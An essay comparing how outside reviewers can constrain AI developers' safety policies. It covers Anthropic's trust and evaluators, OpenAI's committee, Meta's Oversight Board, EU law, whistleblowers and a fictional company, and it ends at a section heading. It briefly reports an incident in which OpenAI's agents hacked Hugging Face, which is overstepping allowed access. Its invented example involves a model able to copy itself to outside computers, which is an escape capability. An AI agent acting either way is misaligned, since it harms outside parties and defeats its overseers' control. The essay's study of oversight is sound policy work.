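Since 2023, Anthropic's board has had to approve every change to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company explained in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under the current text, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The trustees are entitled to give their opinion, but the board can adopt a change they oppose.

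Nobody outside the company could have voided the new version. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, if they materially change it, to publish their reasons within 30 days. It does not let the state reject a change for weakening the framework. Anthropic also complies with such laws through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the RSP remains voluntary.

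The company is free to amend the RSP and has done so often. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, a faster pace than the Knesset's amendments to the Basic Laws in its busiest recent years. Most of the changes were small, and some gave outsiders more power.

What a reviewer could do about such a change depends on what it is allowed to decide, whether the company must obey its decisions, who appoints and pays the reviewer, and whether it can publish its findings. Existing reviewers differ considerably on all four.

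### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make directors answerable to the public. The trust is meant to provide that accountability.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five voting trustees and holds special Class T shares that let it elect directors. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the shares also give the trustees advance notice of certain important board decisions. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which states that no trustee has a financial stake in the company. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board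 as its seventh member.

The trust's strongest power is therefore to appoint directors. It cannot cancel a board decision, but it can choose directors who are less likely to make decisions it dislikes. This works slowly, and the directors it appoints must use their own judgment, so they may conclude that a change the trustees oppose is good for the company and the public.

Under the RSP, as Anthropic revised it in April 2026, the trustees can request an outside review of one of the risk reports in which the company assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. The choice of outside reviewers also needs the trustees' approval.

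The trustees have a veto in one kind of case. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. But if they want to go ahead largely because competitors' models create much of the same danger anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic used similar reasoning to justify dropping its pledge. The trustees can therefore block a particular use of this argument, although they could not keep it out of the policy itself.

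The board could remove this veto by amending the RSP after consulting the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a supermajority of stockholders can go further and change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the arrangement called it a failsafe that protects stockholders. Like Israel's Supreme Court, the trust draws its authority from rules that the people it restrains can rewrite. How serious this is depends on how large the majority has to be and how widely the shares are held.

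The RSP entitles the trustees to regular briefings but gives them no right to publish their advice. The public has no way of knowing whether they objected to version 3.0.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a reviewer with more direct power, the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. One was that the committee could require safety measures that the company must carry out, including halting the release of a model.

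The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the foundation's board appoints its members. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the committee was only partly separate from the people whose decisions it reviewed.

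The reviewer's authority to halt releases would not let it void a change to OpenAI's safety framework, but it could still stop the release of a model that the new framework allowed. That might matter more, because a weaker framework does no harm until the company relies on it to release something dangerous.

Outsiders cannot tell how the committee uses this power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

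The attorneys general give the arrangement some state backing, since they supervise charities and could go to court if OpenAI broke the conditions. They would be enforcing the committee's right to decide, and they did not promise to judge a model's safety themselves. If the committee approved every release, they would have little to enforce.

### METR and access from inside

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. It can publish, but it can't stop a release or cancel a policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and depends on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions.

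In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access.

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

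These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. It also reported that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. A reviewer that can walk away has some bargaining power if the company wants the credibility of the reviewer's name.

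OpenAI is further behind. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). In October, when METR's team was already working at Anthropic, Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan.

### A disagreement about a threshold

METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports from outside under an earlier arrangement. Its latest review shows how much a reviewer can achieve by disagreeing in public. The dispute was about AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic worries that such systems could bring every other danger sooner, and the RSP sets a threshold for them.

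Under version 3.4, the company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the resources and methods behind a model normally improve ninefold in a year, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

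The July revision added that the threshold depends on the overall rate of progress. Suppose AI tools would double the pace of research but a shortage of computing power halves it. The overall rate stays the same, so Anthropic has not crossed the threshold, even though its researchers depend heavily on AI. The company reasoned that in such a case progress might well continue at its old pace instead of accelerating. This is sensible enough, but it is a weakness of the arrangement that the company being judged can revise the test. Anthropic made this revision one week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR went on to assess.

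METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A longer METR report published the same day estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

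Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, according to its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026). METR may not have changed the company's mind, since an earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

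The determination ought to affect whether outside review is required. The RSP requires it when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote on 9 November that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Anthropic could therefore argue that the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, so the duty to seek outside review has not yet begun. Anthropic has been inviting reviews voluntarily, so this may make no difference for now, but it would matter if the company ever wanted to avoid one.

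Even a compulsory review could not delay a decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. The company sends it to outside reviewers within a week of that, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. METR's review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic has said it would like reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

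Redactions limit what readers can learn from a review. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that a full account would have shown other developers how to go faster.

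McCandlish's argument is hard to dismiss, because the information might be dangerous. But outsiders have to take METR's word for the conclusion and Anthropic's for the redactions. When a court publishes a judgment, the public can at least follow its reasoning from the evidence to the result.

### Reviewers that the company pays

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the second level receive less information but may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological threats, is at this level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom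 afterwards.

The consulting firm Accenture is the largest of the new partners. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models, look for ways around their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. They also admitted no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

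Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator may be gentle with a client it hopes to keep. Accounting firms have this problem even though they work under detailed standards and can lose their licences. The RSP's rules for reviewers of risk reports exclude teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Accenture could probably meet that test because it has many other clients, but losing a contract of this size would still hurt it.

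About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer can report that a risk assessment was late or that the company failed to brief the trustees. It is not supposed to judge whether the company's decisions were safe, and a properly approved decision to weaken the policy would pass the review.

### The auditor in the White House accord

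On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

Anthropic says it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which implies that each company finds its own. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would break its word to the president, which might hurt the company while Trump is in office but have no consequences under his successor.

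In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats the accord as a beginning. He writes that it "advocated similar steps" to Anthropic's own and calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. This is some evidence that even a company that has volunteered for review does not expect voluntary review to be enough. Anthropic also has an interest in the law requiring its competitors to do what it already does.

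### Meta's Oversight Board

None of these arrangements has lasted long enough to show how a company behaves when a reviewer repeatedly rules against it. The best record comes from social media, where Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board issued its first decisions in January 2021.

The board can order Meta to restore or remove a post. Under the board's charter, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, either as part of a decision or in a separate policy opinion. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may reject them. Meta pays for the board through a trust that it cannot revoke. It also chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other early members. The board publishes its decisions with reasons.

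In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had consistently followed its binding decisions and had implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. If that is right, a company can for five years obey a private reviewer that has no state behind it, and take most of its advice.

Both figures should be read with some care, though. Restoring one post is almost no burden on Meta. Recommendations range from translating a rule into another language to changing how the company treats heads of state, and a reviewer that wants a good record can make more of the easy ones. A cautious court can achieve perfect compliance in the same way. The board also counts its own successes.

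A case from 2023 shows the difference between the two kinds of ruling. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a video he posted on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. The board issued a binding order to remove it and a non-binding recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but rejected the suspension, which might have led to a serious conflict with a government.

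The board has even less influence over changes to the rules as a whole. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its normal procedure. The board could still decide individual cases under the new rules, but it could not restore the old ones. Anthropic's revision of the RSP was also a change to the rules as a whole, and even a reviewer with the powers of the board, the longest-established private reviewer in the technology industry, could not have stopped it.

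### Reviewers backed by law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

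The Commission does not need a developer's consent to begin a review, and the developer neither chooses nor pays it. It can publish its decisions but must protect trade secrets. A developer that objects can go to the EU's courts, much as Kenya's attorney general appealed to a higher court.

Even so, the Commission could not simply have voided version 3.0 of the RSP. It enforces the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. If a company's new framework left such a risk untreated, the Commission could act against the model, whatever the framework allowed. But it would have no reason to act if a company broke a voluntary promise that went further than the law. Its powers also concern the EU market, so it probably has less control over a model that a company uses only for its own research in California. The danger of accelerating AI research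 would first appear in this kind of internal use.

The Illinois law SB 315 will require audits from 2028. A developer can't end these audits by amending its own policy, as it can with the reviews that policy sets up. A duty to undergo an audit is still weaker than a duty to follow the auditor's recommendations, and its effect depends largely on whether regulators, investors or customers act on a bad report. The 2028 start is also distant for an industry in which one company rewrote its safety framework five times in less than five months.

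The table compares the main bodies already operating. It leaves out the Illinois audits, which have not begun, and the accord's auditors, whose terms each company still has to settle.

| Reviewer | What it may decide | Must the company obey? | Who appoints or pays it | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who sits on Anthropic's board; whether to approve certain risk reports | Yes, but the board or stockholders can change its powers | Existing trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic | The RSP gives it no such right |
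| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Whether to halt a release | Yes | The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints it | Its proceedings are confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | What risks it sees and whether it agrees with the company | No | Anthropic invites it; donors pay | Yes, with redactions that it can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Whether one chapter of a risk report is sound | No | Anthropic invites it | Only with approval |
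| Meta's Oversight Board | Whether a post stays up; what rules to recommend | Yes on posts, no on rules | Meta pays through a trust and helped to choose the first members | Yes |
| European Commission | Whether a model meets EU law | Yes, subject to appeal | EU member states and the European Parliament | Yes, except for trade secrets |

Among the AI companies' own reviewers, those that can bind the company do not report to the public, while METR reports publicly but cannot bind anyone. Companies have an understandable reason to keep these powers separate, since a reviewer that could both stop a model and publicly explain why could do a company a great deal of damage. But if OpenAI's committee gave an order and the company ignored it, the public might never find out. If Anthropic ignored METR, the public would know, but Anthropic would not have disobeyed an order, because METR has no power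 to give one.

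## Which supports an AI safety reviewer could rely on

Unlike the AI companies' own reviewers, the courts in Israel and Kenya could both void a decision and publish their reasons, and they had state law behind them. Someone who believes that private reviewers can still restrain AI developers might argue from those courts like this:

1. The courts prevailed over their governments without any force of their own.
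2. They did so through self-executing rulings, intermediaries, the public cost of defiance and their own restraint.
3. None of these supports depends on sovereign backing.
4. A body that reviews an AI developer could have the same supports.

Each of these premises is overstated, so together they don't show that a reviewer with no state behind it could make a developer keep its safety commitments. But the parts that are true show what such a reviewer would need.

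### What the courts' success proves

The claim that the courts prevailed rests on two confrontations. Defiance would have been pointless in Israel, where the government had no order to refuse in January 2024, and hard in Kenya, where President Kenyatta would have needed the electoral commission to run an unlawful referendum. When a ruling required the losing side to act, as with the Knesset's vote for a state comptroller, that side could wait. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that a court without coercive power can prevail if the losing side needs help from someone it does not control.

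AI developers seldom need such help. A company's own engineers train its models on computers it owns or rents, and a training run can continue until somebody stops it. A developer that ignores its reviewer is in much the same position as the Knesset speaker who left a vote off the agenda.

Some of the four supports are also better established than others. There is good evidence that it matters who has to act, but the evidence for restraint and for public anger at defiance is much weaker. Designers of an AI reviewer would do best to start by deciding who must act, and to treat public anger as a possible bonus.

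### What state law contributed

Premise 3, that the supports would work without the state, is doubtful. These rulings depended on judges and election officials whom state law obliged to follow them, and officials who refuse can face damages claims and contempt convictions. Even the public backlash against defiance depends partly on the law, because some voters object to a government that breaks it. If a private panel declares a company's decision void, nobody has to treat the declaration as more than an opinion. Restraint is the only support that a private body can clearly copy, since anyone can decide to ask for less.

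A reviewing body doesn't always need state law to be obeyed, though. Meta obeyed its Oversight Board's orders about individual posts for five years, losing little each time. Governments often comply with international courts that have no sovereign above them, but their treaty partners might retaliate if they didn't. A reviewer can evidently do without the law when obeying a ruling takes little sacrifice or when others are ready to punish disobedience. Halting the training of a new model is expensive, so an AI reviewer would need others who were ready to punish a developer for disobeying.

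State law may also favor the developer over an AI reviewer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. An evaluator who broke such a contract could expect the developer to sue. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor might fear a lawsuit over honest findings that hurt a company's products or share price. The Kenyan judges did not have to worry that Kenyatta would sue them over the lost referendum. Because auditors usually have far less money than developers, the threat of a lawsuit may lead them to turn down the most dangerous systems, where their work would be most valuable.

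### What a company can do to its reviewer

A government that dislikes a supreme court can leave judgeships unfilled, but it can't dismiss the court at a month's notice. A company can usually end its reviewer's contract or decline to invite the reviewer back, and this possibility affects what reviewers write. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the hack of the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to Reuters, they told readers that they had drafted and redacted their report with a concern in mind, which was that developers might be deterred from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They also stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Their concern is sensible and they were open about it, but nobody can know what the report would have said without it.

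The company also influences who reviews it and what they can see. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they may interview. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls the four good choices, but he too concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

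Apollo's terms show how detailed these limits can be. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may not publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know that something is missing.

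Outsiders cannot see whether a company has stopped a training run, whereas everyone in Kenya could see that no referendum took place. Even an invited reviewer may struggle to find out what happened. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

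Model tests are also hard to rely on. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very hard to make sure that results are informative outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model. A reviewer can therefore judge a company's text more reliably than its model. Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework and see whether the company has removed a promise. But whether a model has become dangerous enough to trigger the promise is a scientific question, and a company that wants to evade a ruling can always contest the answer.

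### An invented example: the deleted promise

Suppose that a fictional developer called Tarnwell promises in its safety framework that if a model can copy itself to outside computers without help, the company will halt training until it has improved its security. A test then shows that a model can do this, and a 90-day halt would cost Tarnwell $900 million. Tarnwell's board deletes the promise, and an outside panel declares the deletion void.

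The panel needs a standard to judge by. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework is good enough. A compliance reviewer would have to approve the deletion if the board had followed the procedure for changes. Tarnwell's founders could have avoided this with a clause barring the company from weakening a commitment while it is training a model that the commitment covers. If they had included one, the panel would only have to read the clause, and would need no theory about the framework's basic structure.

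Suppose also that Tarnwell would lose $1.5 billion in business and staff if outsiders concluded that it had broken its promise. To carry on training, it can either openly ignore the panel or restore the promise and claim that the test result was a mistake. Outsiders who hear about the dispute have a 30 per cent chance of seeing through that claim. The table shows the average cost to Tarnwell of each course, for comparison with the $900 million it saves by not halting.

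| The panel's power | Openly ignoring the panel | Claiming the test was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 10% × $1.5 billion = $150 million | 3% × $1.5 billion = $45 million |
| May publish | $1.5 billion | 30% × $1.5 billion = $450 million |
| Signature required | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

If the panel is only advisory, it sends a confidential opinion to the board. A director may change her mind after reading it, which would be a real success. Otherwise Tarnwell carries on, since the company's only worry is a leak, which the table lists as 10 per cent likely.

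A panel that may publish can post its ruling the same afternoon. Openly refusing would now cost Tarnwell more than halting training, so it restores the promise. It then announces that its engineers have found a flaw in the test. Outsiders can't check this, most give the company the benefit of the doubt, and training continues. Tarnwell has evaded the ruling instead of defying it, as governments often do. If its customers care less than the example assumes, and only $400 million of business is at stake, openly refusing would cost less than halting, so Tarnwell would not need the excuse.

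Under the strictest arrangement, Tarnwell needs the panel's signature both to change the framework and to begin each new stage of training. Its main customers' contracts let them suspend payment if the signature is missing, and the table assumes that they do. Disputing the test without getting the signature no longer saves Tarnwell any money, so it has to persuade the panel that the test was wrong or improve its security.

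The panel can make itself easier to obey by asking for less, for example by letting the deletion apply only from the next model onwards. Israel's Supreme Court similarly postponed the amendment that protected Netanyahu. Tarnwell's board would keep its right to change the company's policy but lose the immediate benefit that made the deletion suspicious.

### Making a refusal take effect by itself

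The signature works in the example because it makes training stop, rather than continue, when nobody acts. Declaring the deletion void restores a sentence in a document, but Tarnwell still has to stop its computers. If each stage of training needs fresh approval, the panel can stop training by withholding it.

Homewood and colleagues consider three ways a company could respond to a bad review. It could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. The company would choose the actions and the key areas before the review began, which would make it harder to excuse itself afterwards. But even the most comprehensive package they suggest requires delay only until the company complies in key areas, and they allow the company to act only on the findings it agrees with. That allowance makes the review close to advice, so Tarnwell's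 rule would have to leave it out.

An alternative is a certificate that lapses. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions on which their approval rests, such as the model's version and safety settings. If any of these changes materially, the certificate is automatically downgraded until the auditors have looked again. Deleting a promise to halt training would surely count as a material change. They admit that there is no agreement yet on what should trigger a new review of an AI system, and that these systems change unusually often. This is a much smaller problem for the deletion of a written promise than for gradual shifts in a model's behaviour, where it is greatest.

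A certificate or signature is useful only if Tarnwell cannot remove the requirement on its own. Changing the rule that demands the signature should also require a signature, just as Kenya's list of protected matters includes the amendment rules. The notice period for ending the panel's contract should be longer than any halt the company might want to avoid. If Tarnwell must give a year's notice, it cannot avoid a 90-day halt to a model by dismissing the panel.

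A company can weaken a reviewer through money without dismissing anyone, which is the worry about Anthropic's payments to Accenture. Brundage and colleagues write that payment should never depend on the result, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that do not rely on the audited company. In other fields, independence rules often treat a client as a threat once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture also had a joint business group with Anthropic before it became an evaluator. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company.

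A good objection to making a panel this strong is that it may be wrong, and in the example a false alarm costs $900 million. Tarnwell would need somewhere to appeal, and Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disagreements that the auditor and the company can't settle. As long as training stays halted in the meantime, an appeal would also give the company a lawful way to act on its anger, as it did for Kenyatta's side.

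If developers needed an outsider's signature to weaken their frameworks, they might write frameworks that commit them to very little. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because it did not want to be bound while its competitors were free. A private arrangement can't prevent developers from promising less, although customers or investors might insist on stronger promises.

### Employees

Employees at Tarnwell have to start the next stage of training, so they are the intermediaries closest to the decision. They can have more power than a board. When OpenAI's directors used their legal authority to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, most of the company's employees sided with him and threatened to leave, and he was back within days. An AI reviewer cannot assume that employees will support it, especially since many own shares that gain value when the company moves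 fast.

Employees who want to help a reviewer are taking a risk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information.

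Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the dismissals may discourage other employees either way. In their open letter, the three researchers said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The researchers also said that they had consulted directors and senior executives in their dealings with outside groups, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. An employee who reads this may conclude that even permission from senior management would not protect them. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

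The law offers these employees limited help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protection in the United States is generally stronger for public employees than for those in private companies, which build most of the leading models. A deeper problem, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), is that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in June 2024. A Tarnwell engineer who reported the deleted promise would be reporting something companies are generally free to do.

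A bill in Congress would partly close this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The Tarnwell engineer might well qualify if she reported the test result along with the deletion. But the bill mainly protects people who pass on information, so it is less clear that it would help a colleague who only refused to start the next stage of training.

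Protection from dismissal may not be enough to make people come forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and suggests that a programme works better if it also offers financial rewards, anonymity and advice, and has enough staff and money. Rewards could matter a great deal in the AI industry. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the story, but few people would take that risk.

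The study has only 30 cases and no matching group of people who stayed silent, so it can't show how much any one feature helps. It also deals with breaches of regulations, and a private reviewer has no regulations to enforce. A reviewer could still copy some of the features by offering anonymity and legal advice to employees who contact it.

### Cloud providers, insurers, customers and investors

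If Tarnwell rents its computers, the company that owns them could cut off its access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that providers of computing power keep records of large customers, verify what they are doing and act against those who break the rules. The proposal depends on legal duties, and its main example was an executive order by President Biden that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Without such a duty, a cloud provider that enforced a private panel's ruling would turn away one of its largest customers, which might sue.

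Cloud companies also have financial ties to the developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so no outside provider could refuse to serve it. A cloud company might still agree in advance to suspend service if a panel withheld its signature, but the developer would have to accept that term while relations were good and would have little reason to.

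Insurers look more promising, though their influence depends on how much insurance developers want. They charge less for risks they understand, so if they required audits, a developer that dismissed its auditor would pay more or lose its cover. But a company can lose only what it owns, which limits how much insurance it wants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether AI developers will be "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

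Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million, because it goes bankrupt after the first $50 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save the public $2.5 billion on average and the developer $250 million. The developer won't pay for it, and neither will an insurer that covers only the developer's own losses.

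Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most likely to work for the everyday risks of using AI systems, and less likely to work for the deeply uncertain risks of developing new models. A promise to halt training is meant to deal with those development risks, so Tarnwell's panel should not expect much help from an insurer.

Customers have more direct leverage, because they can write the reviewer's verdict into their contracts. Governments could do the same, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they require audits before buying AI for sensitive fields such as health and defence. This would be practical, because a purchasing official has to check for a valid certificate anyway and needs no view on AI safety. However, some developers sell little to businesses or governments, and one, Safe Superintelligence, has not made selling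 a product a priority. A customer who depends on the best available model may also waive the clause rather than go without the model.

Investors can punish a company quickly, but they may punish it for the wrong thing. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned while its board was investigating a security matter. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the company lost about $1 trillion in market value within days, and the board reinstated him after pressure from President Trump. Shareholders might react just as badly if Tarnwell obeyed its panel and halted its best model.

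Investors are more useful for making a company tell the truth. A business that sells shares to the public can be sued if it misleads buyers about important facts. If Tarnwell's prospectus said that no model could go forward without the panel's signature, the company would need to correct that statement before abandoning the rule. State law would support the panel on this one point, although it would protect the shareholders and not the public.

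### A guaranteed right to publish

Most of these outsiders can act only if they hear about the ruling, and developers have promised that they will. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. Yet Reuters reported that both companies then sought control over publication, although Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Negotiators can evidently interpret the same public promise very differently, so the reviewer needs the exact publication terms in its contract before it begins.

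Some contracts already contain such terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies it studied had no right to approve the publication. In May, METR (2026) also published a review of the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey had too small a sample and overly broad questions. Criticism this specific is useful even to readers who can't see the evidence, because they can check whether the company's next report has fixed the fault.

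Tarnwell's panel would need more than the right to announce that the deletion is void. The company's cheapest option was to dispute the test, and this pays as long as outsiders see through it less than 60 per cent of the time, since 60 per cent of $1.5 billion is $900 million. The panel would have to publish its own view of the test, which would require access to the model and to the people who ran the experiment. It should also be free to say what the company withheld. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for similar conditions, such as independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

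Publication can also spread dangerous knowledge, which is the reason Sam McCandlish gave for Anthropic's redactions to METR's review. A neutral arbitrator could rule on individual redactions, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, so that neither the company nor the reviewer alone decides what is too dangerous to publish.

### Borrowing force from the state

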